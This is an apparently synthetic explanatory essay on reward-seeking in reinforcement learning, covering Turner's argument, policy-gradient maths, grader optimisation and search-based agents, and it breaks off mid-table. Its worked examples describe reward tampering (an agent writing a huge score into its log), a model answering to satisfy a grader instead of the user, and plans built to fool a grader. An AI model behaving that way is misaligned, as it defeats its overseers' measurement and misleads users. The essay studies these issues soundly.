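# Optimising a Feedback Signal and Pursuing the Outcome It Measures

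## Outcomes, graders and signals: four things a trained system might pursue

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used it to teach robots to walk and programs to play chess. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use it heavily to improve how those models reason and write software.

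Designers want a certain outcome, such as a working program, and supply a score meant to measure it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that such measures are rarely perfect, whether people write them by hand or a machine learns them from data. They often mix what people want for its own sake with what people believe will help them get it. A system trained on the score may therefore have learned to pursue the intended outcome, the score itself, or something that happened to accompany both. As long as these coincide, it makes little practical difference which one the system learned to pursue.

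### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's standard textbook, describe a loop between an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state and selects an action. One step later it receives a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. For a robot arm, the actions might be voltages at each joint. For a language model working on software, an action can be the next fragment of text or, described more coarsely, a whole command such as running a file.

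The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In current systems, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers written θ.

Many tasks break up into episodes, separate attempts with a beginning and an end, like single games of chess. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode. After step t, with T as the last step, it is

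G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

Developers of language models commonly give a single reward at the end, so the return at every step equals that reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode more carefully, as a set of actions that share a reward. If a model writes a program and then earns a separate score for checking its work, the writing and the checking belong to different episodes, even though both appear in one transcript.

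Here, "grader" means whatever produces the reward. A grader can be a person, a set of automatic tests, another AI system, or a reward model, which is a second network that developers train to predict how highly people would rate an output. The signal is the number that the grader sends to the training algorithm.

During training, the algorithm uses rewards to change the weights. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed, and the policy continues to turn situations into actions even if no reward arrives.

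### One task, four targets

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, has to write a function that reads a date from text and returns the day, month and year. The user specifies that dates with slashes put the day first, so 03/04/2026 means 3 April. The grader runs ten tests, each for one date format, and gives a point for every test the function passes. It generates new dates for each test so that the function can't pass by storing the answers. The tenth test covers dates with slashes, but its author mistakenly put the month first, so it would expect 4 March for 03/04/2026. A correct function therefore earns nine points, while a function that reads dates with slashes month first but is otherwise correct earns ten. The grader writes the score to a log file, which the training algorithm reads.

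In a fuller version, the reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score for the quality of the code. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) analyse a coding agent of this sort in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They point out that an agent which cares only about passing the correct tests would get more reward if it also passed the erroneous ones and scored well with the reward model.

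After training on many tasks like this, the agent might pursue working code, which is the outcome. It might instead pursue passing the tests. This is a correlate, something that accompanied high reward in training whether or not anyone wanted it for its own sake. It might pursue the grader's approval, which is the overall verdict from the tests and any reward model. Or it might pursue the signal, which is the number in the log. Passing the tests and getting the grader's approval coincide as long as the grader consists only of the tests.

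The table shows what an agent with each of these targets would choose. In the leftmost situation, someone has repaired the tenth test, nobody disagrees about style, and the agent has no access to the log. Each of the other situations changes one of those conditions.

| The agent pursues | All tests are right | One test is wrong | The grader likes a style the user dislikes | The agent can edit the log |
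|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code (outcome) | Writes a correct function | Puts the day first and scores nine | Writes a correct function in the user's style | Writes a correct function and leaves the log alone |
| Passing tests (correlate) | Writes a correct function | Puts the month first and scores ten | Writes a correct function in either style | Writes a correct function and leaves the log alone |
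| The grader's approval (evaluation) | Writes a correct function | Puts the month first and scores ten | Writes a correct function in the grader's style | Writes a correct function and leaves the log alone |
| The logged number (signal) | Writes a correct function | Puts the month first and scores ten | Writes a correct function in the grader's style | Enters a huge score, whatever the code does |

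When all the tests are right, the four agents hand in the same function and receive the same ten points. An observer could not tell them apart, however many times they did this, and equal scores give the training algorithm no basis for favouring one agent over another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, starts from this difficulty. A model that pursues the grader's judgment and a model that pursues the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

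No single situation in the table distinguishes all four agents. The wrong test distinguishes the agent that pursues working code from the other three, but not those three from one another. For that, an investigator needs the style conflict, which distinguishes the agent that pursues approval from the one that pursues passing tests, and the editable log, which identifies the agent that pursues the number.

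The style conflict is easy to build. Python programmers can write the same repeated operation as a for-loop, over several lines, or as a list comprehension, on one line. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes training models to believe that the grader favoured one form while users or developers favoured the other. The code works either way, so the model's choice of form can show whose preference it follows. The same account also reports a more direct conflict, in which a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. The researchers picked that transcript by hand, so it shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

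The editable log breaks a textbook assumption. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same physical body, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. They allow that an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed. But a coding agent with write access to the machine that stores its score can also change that score.

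In the example, the training algorithm reads the log, so the logged number and the signal are the same. But developers could keep a copy for their own records and feed the algorithm from elsewhere. Mallen and Shlegeris note that an agent that edits only the record then gains nothing in training, because the reward used in the weight updates doesn't change. Redwood Research describes the reverse case, an agent that seeks the reward used in the updates. If a bug let it overwrite that number, it would do so even if the tests failed and the log showed a low score.

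### What "pursues" means

The table suggests a definition. An agent pursues X if it reliably chooses actions that it expects to bring about X, even when different actions would bring about the alternatives. Only its choices in these conflicts are evidence of which one it pursues.

The word "expects" matters because a conflict between two targets reveals which one an agent is pursuing only if the agent is aware of the conflict. An agent that wants to give the user working code, but has misread the instructions and believes that the month comes first, will write the same function as the agent that wants to pass the tenth test. Similarly, an agent that wants a high number in the log, but doesn't know it can edit the file, will work for the grader's approval like any other agent.

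The definition concerns behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. Mallen and Shlegeris use "X-seeker" similarly, for a pattern inside the network that favours whatever actions it believes will lead to X. They stress that this is a model for predicting decisions and does not imply that some part of the network is structured like a belief or a motive. For the case where X is reward, Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, strictly defines a "reward optimiser" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In his example, the optimiser would take the reward for eating pizza without eating it. An agent can meet this definition, too, without containing any explicit representation of reward. The agent in the bottom row of the table is the clearest case, since it will choose a high number over working code whenever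 it can have only one of them.

Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" more broadly, to mean the degree to which a model represents its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The term covers agents that want approval for its own sake and agents that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In one respect, Højmark and colleagues require more than Turner does, because they exclude a policy that scores well out of habit without representing a grader.

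Since reward-seeking comes in degrees, it can also vary with the setting. The same researchers suggest that a model might rely on what tends to satisfy users in ordinary conversation, but reason about graders when a task resembles its training tasks. The four agents in the table are pure types, but a real model may pursue different targets on different kinds of task, or a mixture of targets.

### The algorithm's objective and the policy's goal

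Sutton and Barto write of reinforcement learning in general, "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." This sentence has two readings, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

On one reading it describes the training algorithm. The algorithm has an objective, which engineers wrote down and which a formula can express:

J(θ) = the expected return of an episode in which the policy π_θ chooses the actions

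Training is a search for weights θ that make J(θ) larger. So "the agent learns to maximise reward" means that training tends to produce policies that collect a lot of reward. This is still an idealisation, because real training stops well short of the maximum.

On the other reading, the sentence means that the trained policy selects its actions because it expects them to lead to reward. The formula doesn't imply this. J takes a set of weights and returns a number. The policy takes a situation and returns an action, and that calculation need not involve reward. When all the tests are right, every agent in the table scores ten out of ten and so fits the first reading, but only the agent that pursues the logged number fits the second.

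The textbook's wording makes this confusion easy. Its "agent" is by definition both the learner and the decision maker, so one noun covers the algorithm that changes the weights and the policy that the weights produce. This is harmless when stating a learning problem, but it causes trouble when someone asks what a finished language model is pursuing. Whether reward tends to become a trained policy's goal is disputed, and the definition of reinforcement learning cannot settle it.

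In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. Their simplest example is a bottle cap. Its designer searched for a shape that keeps water in, and the cap does this without searching for anything. They also note that once training has ended, a system's output no longer depends on the training objective. If the developers of the date-parsing agent deleted the ten tests and the log, the agent would still write the same functions. Its belief that a grader was present could still affect its choices, and it might keep that belief after the grader was gone.

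Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the designers want. Inner alignment is the match between the goal the trained system pursues and the training objective. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives a classic example of an outer failure, in which a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. To illustrate an inner failure, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the doors or, just as competently, for anything red.

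The two kinds of mismatch can also cancel out. The tenth test is an outer failure, because the objective now rewards code that the user does not want. An agent with perfect inner alignment would follow that objective and get the month wrong. The agent that puts the day first anyway is misaligned with the objective, but it is the only one of the four that gives the user a working function. Cases like this are one reason researchers disagree about how much a flawless training objective would achieve.

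## How a reward changes a network without being its goal

Developers train language models on rewards mainly with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights directly so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Williams (1992) described the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Its one-line update rule shows where the reward enters the calculation.

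### Deriving the update rule

Consider a policy that makes a single choice. It takes action a with probability π_θ(a), and the grader then gives reward r(a). The training objective is the expected reward, which weights each action's reward by its probability:

J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) r(a)

To make J larger, the algorithm needs its gradient, written ∇J. This is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast J would rise if that weight rose a little. Changing the weights alters the probabilities but leaves the reward for each action as it was, so

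∇J(θ) = Σ_a r(a) ∇π_θ(a)

This sum runs over every possible action, whereas the algorithm learns the reward only for the action that the policy took. A rule of calculus gets round the problem. The slope of a quantity's logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. That means ∇π = π ∇log π, and

∇J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) [ r(a) ∇log π_θ(a) ]

The right-hand side is an average of the bracketed term over the actions that the policy takes. A single action therefore gives an estimate of the gradient that is noisy but correct on average. REINFORCE takes a step in that direction:

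Δθ = α × r × ∇log π_θ(a)

The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. Engineers choose the learning rate α, a small number that scales every step. The reward r also multiplies the gradient. A positive reward moves the weights in the gradient's direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged.

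In a longer episode, the algorithm applies the same rule to every action, with the return in place of r. If a language model gets one reward at the end of an answer, plain REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for every fragment of the answer by the same number, including fragments that did not affect the reward.

### The rule in numbers

The smallest possible policy has one parameter θ and takes an action with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). For this formula, the slope of the log-probability is one minus the probability. At θ = 0 the probability is 0.50 and the slope is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, one update gives:

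| Reward | Change in θ | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.4 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.4 × −1 × 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.45 |

A reward of 10 has the same effect as a reward of 1 at ten times the learning rate. The effect also depends on how often the policy already takes the action. If it does so 99 per cent of the time, the slope is only 0.01, and a reward of 1 moves θ by 0.004.

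Plain REINFORCE is erratic when all the rewards are positive. The date-parsing agent's faulty tenth test gives ten points for reading 03/04/2026 month first and nine for the correct reading, day first. If the agent is equally likely to do either and happens to put the day first, the nine points raise the probability of doing so again from 0.50 to 0.86, although the other reading scores higher. Engineers therefore subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the typical reward, and multiply the gradient of the log-probability by the difference instead of the raw reward. With a baseline of 9.5, the same nine points count as −0.5, and the probability falls to about 0.48. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average, because the gradients of the log-probability, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, add up to zero.

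Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used refinement, takes several small steps on each batch of attempts and compares each action's new probability with its old one. At a common setting, PPO stops using a batch to raise the probability of a better-than-baseline action once that probability has grown by a fifth. In the table's second row, it would stop soon after the probability reached 0.60.

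The reward appears only in the training program's arithmetic. The one-parameter policy stores only θ, so it cannot represent reward, yet reward still trains it. A larger network may contain such a representation. A coding agent, for instance, may read its test results. PPO also normally involves a critic, a network that learns to predict the return and so supplies the baseline. But the critic only helps to calculate updates and chooses no actions, and developers can discard it when training ends.

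### Turner's argument

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* builds on this mechanism. In one example, a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot works, its network processes information about rubbish, bins and its own movements. The updates therefore strengthen rules such as grabbing rubbish that appears in the centre of its view, and they can do this without the network representing the button.

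Turner questions whether the robot would seize the button if it later worked out that the button causes the updates. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but training has never strengthened a tendency to choose actions in order to be updated. He thinks the everyday meaning of "reward" leads people to expect the robot to seize the button, and suggests replacing the word with "cognition-updater".

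Turner describes how training could produce a reward optimiser in his strict sense. If an agent already chooses some actions because it expects reward, and reward follows, training will strengthen that way of choosing. But he argues that something has to start this process. In 2022 he saw no more reason for an untrained agent to choose an action because it would bring reward than because it would make the wall blue.

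In the revised text of his post, Turner claims that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He originally claimed that in policy-gradient methods, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but he withdrew this in November 2022 as not true in general. People often summarise the argument using the original claim, which is slightly wrong.

A toy version of the robot shows the difference. Its probability of grabbing depends on a weighted sum of three features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent: rubbish is in view, the wall is blue, and the network predicts a button press. This sum replaces θ in the earlier formula, and the three weights start at 1, 0 and 0. In a blue room with rubbish in view and no predicted button press, the robot grabs with probability 0.73. If it grabs and receives a reward of 1, the rule changes the weights to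 about 1.11, 0.11 and 0.

The blue wall did not affect the decision, yet its weight grew as much as the weight for rubbish. The weight for the prediction about the button did not change, because the network was not making that prediction. If it had been, that weight would also have grown by 0.11. So an update can strengthen anything that was active in the network at the time and would make the action more likely, whether or not it influenced the choice.

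In varied training the blue wall should lose its advantage, since in some blue rooms grabbing will earn less than the baseline. An accurate prediction of reward would correlate with reward in every room and every other task. Turner acknowledged that a broad range of tasks might all strengthen reward-based thinking, while each task-specific skill gains only from its own task. He added that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks.

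In September 2023 Turner added a note clarifying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. "Model-free" means that the agent learns by trial and error, without using a model of the environment to plan ahead. The essay does not address planners designed to maximise reward, which a later section covers. Its claim is also limited to primary motives, because Turner expected intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree.

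### Is a reward function a statement of what is good?

Turner also claims that a reward function is a reinforcement schedule, a plan for strengthening some behaviour and weakening other behaviour. Many researchers instead read it as a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. On that reading, a reward for tidying measures how good a tidy room is. Turner's best example is reward shaping, in which engineers add rewards for intermediate steps. A robot rewarded only for reaching a door might never find it, so engineers might also reward each metre it moves towards the door, even though they don't value that movement in itself.

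Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) present the more usual view through the story of King Midas. The king asks that everything he touches turn to gold, which does not accurately specify his preferences, and the genie optimises exactly what he specified.

Each view is partly right. Because J ranks policies, a designer can reasonably use a reward function to state preferences, and may write a bad one. But the update rule uses each reward only as a multiplier, and a trained system, unlike the genie, need not try to fulfil the specification. Turner's original conclusion that reward is "not an optimization target at all" goes too far if it includes the training algorithm, which does adjust the policy to increase J. He later replaced it with the weaker claim that reward does not automatically describe the trained system's values.

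### What the convergence theorems prove

Some theorems do guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps a table with one number for each state, an estimate of the total reward obtainable from there. It repeatedly replaces each entry by

V(s) ← max_a [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

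In this example, an agent moves between four places in a row: home, a station, a port and an island. It earns 1 for each step it stays at home and 100 for reaching the island, where the episode ends. γ is 0.9, and every entry in the table starts at zero. After one sweep through the table, the port is worth 100, the station 0 and home 1. After the second, the station is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and home 1.9. On the third sweep, staying at home is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 and leaving is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, so the agent leaves, and further sweeps don't change the table.

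If the number of states is finite and γ is below 1, such sweeps provably approach the best achievable values from any starting table. An agent that acts on the finished table will collect the distant reward. In Turner's version of the example, the algorithm would eventually send the agent to the other side of the world for drugs if they were rewarding enough.

Value iteration can do this because the program is given the result and reward of every action. An agent without that information has to learn by trying actions, and the standard guarantees require it to keep trying every action in every state. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Harvard lecture notes, explains that such algorithms have strong convergence guarantees when the states fit in a table, but that tables become infeasible when the states form a continuum. Language models have finitely many states, but far too many to visit.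 With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts a thousand fragments long.

Full exploration would also be dangerous. Turner points out that an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody would build a real-world agent to explore that way. He concludes that the theorems do not apply to real-world agents "even a little".

Policy-gradient methods have a weaker guarantee. Under suitable conditions they settle at a local optimum, where no small change to the weights would increase J. They also learn very slowly about rare actions. Suppose one action earns 100 and the alternative earns nothing, but the one-parameter policy takes the rewarded action only once in a million attempts. At a learning rate of 0.4, the average shift in θ per attempt is about 0.00004. If the action instead earned 1 and the policy took it half the time, the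 average shift would be 0.1, which is 2,500 times larger.

### Why people mostly do not seek reward itself

An agent with foresight may choose not to explore some actions. Turner uses this to explain why few people want to wirehead, or stimulate the brain's reward circuitry directly. He argues that people acquire values, such as caring about dogs, through a process like deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with large neural networks. Someone who cares about dogs can foresee that wireheading would make them stop caring, so their present values give them a reason not to try it. Similarly, a robot that cares about tidying would leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button, and the rubbish would stay on the floor.

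The protection depends on the AI being able to predict what pressing the button would do. Turner therefore advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can, for the same reason that parents should keep cocaine out of a crib.

It is doubtful how far human behaviour supports this account. Turner accepts that some people care strongly about reward and many care about it weakly. He even guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

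In response to Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), one reader argued that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime, and that many would try wireheading if it worked reliably. Another cited obesity, which rose as food became more rewarding to eat. A person protecting their values and a person maximising lifetime reward would both refuse heroin, so refusing it is weak evidence for either explanation. Human brains also have inborn mechanisms that today's training algorithms lack, so evidence about people may not apply to trained networks.

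### Does enough training lead to maximal reward anyway?

The theorems may not apply, but the update rule still pushes towards higher reward, and some critics of Turner argue that with enough training this push is what matters. On their view, a system that understands its situation will score at least as well by choosing what it expects to earn reward as by trying to complete the task, and better wherever reward and task completion differ. Training should therefore favour the policy that aims at reward.

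The date-parsing agent shows that a small difference in reward can have a large effect. The faulty test gives only one point more for the wrong reading. If the agent starts out equally likely to choose either reading, and θ moves by its average amount at each update, the probability of the wrong reading reaches 99 per cent after about 270 updates. The agent needs no unusual exploration, because it tries both readings during ordinary training. Real graders make many errors of this kind, so incomplete exploration will not always keep a policy faithful to the task where the reward differs slightly from it.

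Incomplete exploration offers more protection against elaborate schemes. If editing the score log took a sequence of 300 precise actions, and the agent chose each correctly half the time, it would succeed about once in 10^90 attempts, so no training run would reinforce the behaviour. "Maximal reward" can therefore mean only the most reward among behaviours the agent has a realistic chance of trying.

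A high score doesn't reveal the agent's goal. The agent that puts the month first might have learned a habit for dates written with slashes, or it might be predicting what the grader will reward and supplying it. The title of the essay *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) refers to this difference.

If many tests are faulty, a network that predicts the grader could outscore one that relies on habits, because predicting the grader is one skill that works on all of them, while habits have to form one at a time. Turner replied to critics that a policy's higher score explains why training should favour it, but not how training would find it. In the toy robot, training does not strengthen a prediction of reward that the network never makes, however useful that prediction would be.

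### Language models already know about reward

That answer is weaker for language models. Before any reinforcement learning, developers pretrain them to predict text, including descriptions of graders, rewards and AI systems that pursue them. In 2022 Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed what this would change. In a December 2025 follow-up, he withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began to seek it early in training, before it had learned that reward existed. But language models learn about reward in pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it as soon as they occur.

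The update rule shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a model thinks about its grader before answering with probability p. It succeeds at rate s_G when it does and s_N when it does not, and each success earns 1. If θ is the parameter that sets p, then the average change per attempt is

α × p × (1 − p) × (s_G − s_N)

If thinking about the grader does not help, the average change is zero. If it raises the success rate by ten percentage points, and α is again 0.4, the share of attempts that include it takes about 5,400 updates to grow from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Starting from 0.01 per cent takes about 250,000 updates, and if the model never thinks about its grader, the growth cannot start.

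Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics of this kind, in which the solution a model learns through reinforcement learning can depend on the strategies it tries first.

*Physics of RL* (2026) extends the idea to many tasks. Its toy model divides attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. On a single task, reasoning about reward can come to dominate because it starts out more effective or improves faster. When learning transfers between tasks, increasing the variety of tasks favours such reasoning even if it was rare at first. In simulations, the rarer it was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it dominated.

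Nobody has yet tested the model on an actual network, so these results are still hypotheses about real training. The model assumes that improving a task-specific skill never helps attempts that involve reasoning about reward, which its author considers probably unrealistic. One reader objected that it ignores how hard each skill is to learn. The author also accepts that reward-seeking might never appear, even in an infinitely long training run, because a network could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation.

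Pretraining therefore weakens Turner's prediction that systems trained with reinforcement learning will not primarily pursue reward. He now thinks they are more likely to do so than he did in 2022, partly because pretraining text contains the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and a model that represents itself as a clever AI might act accordingly. Pretraining does not affect his claim that training a policy on reward does not, by definition, make reward its goal, because that claim rests on the update rule, which is the same for a pretrained network. It also does not affect his claim that a reward function does not state what is good, though that claim may have other problems.

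Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and he has specified what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a system that, when it must choose between getting a higher reward signal and doing the task, chooses the signal more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the signal, and its developers must not have told it to maximise reward or fine-tuned it on examples of doing so.

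## Systems that search for high evaluations

In a policy-gradient update, the reward arrives after the agent has acted and changes only what the agent is likely to do later. Some systems use a score before acting. They generate several possible actions, score each one, and carry out the one that scores highest. This step of their program maximises the evaluation over those actions, whatever their networks have learned.

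### Four search methods

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest of these systems. A language model writes n complete answers to one request, a reward model or a set of tests scores them, and the program shows the user only the best-scoring one. If the date-parsing model puts the month first in 1 per cent of the functions it writes, and its code is otherwise correct, a single function will be right 99 per cent of the time. But a program that samples 100 functions and keeps the one with the most points will return a month-first function 63 per cent of the time, because one among the hundred is enough to get the top score. The selection step makes the model's rare mistake the usual result without changing the model's weights.

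Planning with a learned reward function applies the same idea to predicted futures. A tidying robot might have a world model that predicts how a sequence of movements would change the room, and a reward function, learned from people's ratings, that scores the predicted room. Before moving, the robot tries out perhaps a thousand sequences in the world model and scores each result. It makes the first movement of the highest-scoring sequence, looks at the room again and repeats the search. A high score can be wrong because the world model mispredicted the room or because the reward function scored it wrongly.

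AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches a tree of possible continuations before each move. In each simulated game it works down the tree by choosing, in every position s, the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

Q is the average result so far of the simulations that pass through that move, and u is a bonus for moves that the search has barely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, a network estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program averages this estimate into Q for every move along the path. After hundreds of simulations, it plays the move it has explored most. The program uses the true result only when a simulation reaches the end of a game. Otherwise it relies on the network, which learned to predict results from games that AlphaZero played against itself.

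AIXI is a theoretical agent, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that no real computer could run. It searches every possible course of action up to some horizon. Before acting, it scores each one by the total reward it expects, averaged over every computable environment that fits its observations so far:

V(plan) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward the plan earns in environment q)

Here ℓ(q) is the length in bits of a program that generates environment q, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner accepts that AIXI is explicitly a reward maximiser. He expects it would kill people and then wirehead forever, unless its reward were something like a constant. But he considers this irrelevant in practice, because he knows of no real system that becomes more like AIXI as reinforcement learning makes it more capable.

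### Are these methods the exception or the rule?

Turner's essay analyses only model-free methods, though he thinks its main lessons apply more generally. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objects that this focus leaves out much of what reinforcement learning is about. In his view, model-free learning is a fallback for when a system cannot yet do anything smarter. Researchers in the 1990s already expected that advanced systems would learn models of the world and plan with them, as people do. Gwern therefore thinks it perverse to treat AlphaZero as an awkward exception to a rule about model-free methods such as PPO.

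Turner agrees that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from searching directly on an explicit reward, as AIXI does. He denies that AlphaZero is such a system, because its search relies mostly on a network's estimates, and the network plays extremely well without any search. Those estimates might partly reflect something that tended to accompany winning, such as capturing pieces.

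Gwern replies that search corrects such errors. As the tree grows, it reaches the ends of more games, and true results replace the estimates. He regards the network as a cache of answers that the search would otherwise have to work out again. He also points out that Go programs of this type are rewarded for winning, regardless of the margin, so a program that is ahead will give up territory to make its win safer, and one that is behind will take large risks.

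The disagreement is partly about how much search to assume. No computer can search chess or Go to the end from most positions, so AlphaZero maximises a learned estimate of the result. That estimate can be badly wrong. Attackers have beaten KataGo, a strong Go program with a similar design, by steering it into positions that it misjudged. But AlphaZero readily sacrifices pieces or territory when its search rates those moves highest, so it is not pursuing either. It is better described as pursuing wins, though it makes errors that search reduces but does not remove.

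Gwern also argues that a model-free algorithm can train a network that is itself a reward optimiser. In his example, a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter stops the training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the left one. Suppose instead that the same algorithm trains a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, while the experimenter swaps the levers from time to time. This network can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and can continue to do so after its weights stop changing.

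A calculation shows why a few failures should be enough to make the network switch levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the network initially assigns a 1 per cent probability to the levers having just been swapped. A failure is four times as likely on the bad lever, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After three failures the odds are 99 to 64 against a swap, and after four they are 256 to 99 in favour of one. A network that has learned to approximate this calculation chooses whichever lever it estimates is more likely to give a reward.

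The example is a reason not to infer a trained network's goal from the type of algorithm that trained it. It does not show that language models end up in the same state, because the experimenter gave this network its rewards as an input and made following them the only way to succeed. A language model usually never sees its reward, although it may see evidence of it, such as test results.

### Diamonds and ratings of diamonds

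Some proposals for safe AI build a system around the search for high ratings. An actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. For instance, to get an AI that makes diamonds, developers would build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and train the actor to find the plans it rates highest.

Turner calls this grader optimisation, and in 2022 he argued that people should abandon it. His objection applies even if developers give the actor exactly the motive they intended. Such an actor pursues diamonds only as a means to high ratings, so it will search for any plan that the grader overrates. It will prefer a plan that produces no diamonds to one that produces them but has a lower rating.

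A grader optimiser is an agent whose main or only aim is to increase the grader's output. Someone whose sole aim in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun would be a grader optimiser, but a person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not. A person who rewards an agent for touching a diamond during training is not one either, because the reward only shapes the agent and does not settle what the agent will try to achieve.

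Grader optimisation also differs from reward tampering. The grader might be a calculation inside the agent or a hypothetical judgement, such as how Albert Einstein would rate the plan after some thought. An agent can look for plans that would fool Einstein even if it cannot reach him to tamper with his rating.

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, the boy comes to value hard work and good behaviour. In the other, he wants plans that his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, and he uses a mental model of her to rate them. While he is young, he does his homework in both versions.

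As the boy who wants ratings learns more about his mother, he discovers her errors. She has a crush on the gym teacher, and his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans for spending time near that teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that some meaningless scribble on a blackboard makes his model of her return a rating of ten million, when the usual rating is eight or nine. He would then have a strong reason to draw the scribble, while the boy who values hard work has no reason to look for it, since drawing it isn't hard work.

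Turner also describes how the boy who values hard work might plan. His friends are talking about a video game before class, and he predicts that listening will make him daydream during mathematics, so he finds an excuse to walk away. He predicts consequences and chooses between plans, but his aim is to pay attention in class, not to find a plan that he would rate highly. One reader suggested that the boy might ask a friend to perform brain surgery on him to make him more hard-working. Turner accepted that the boy could make an error like this, but distinguished making errors from seeking them out.

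Turner doubts that improving the grader would solve the problem. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally smart actor, and about 90 per cent confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He also questions whether checking a plan is easier than inventing one, as people often claim, when the inventor knows how the checker works and is designing plans to fool it. A rule against suspicious plans doesn't help either, because the rule becomes part of the grader and the actor will look for plans that get past it. He notes that simple goals, such as planting flowers, seem to run into the same trouble as complicated ones, which suggests to him that the fault is in the design rather than the choice of goal.

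### Why more search means larger errors

A search for highly rated plans favours plans that the grader overrates, even if the search isn't designed to fool the grader. Suppose that all the plans are equally good, and that the grader's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated plan is then the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, the grader overrates this plan by about 0.85 if there are 3 plans and by about 3.2 if there are 1,000. Statisticians and economists call this the optimiser's curse.

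An overrated plan can still be a good choice. Suppose the true quality of the plans also varies, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winner's rating is then true quality and half is error. The highest-rated of 1,000 plans gets a rating of about 4.6 and has a true quality of about 2.3. It is much better than the highest-rated of three plans.

Rare, very large errors change the result. Suppose also that one plan in a thousand fools the grader and gets a rating of 100 despite being only average in quality.

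| Plans considered | True quality of the winner with ordinary errors only | Chance that a fooling plan is among them | True quality of the winner with fooling plans |
|---|---|---|---|
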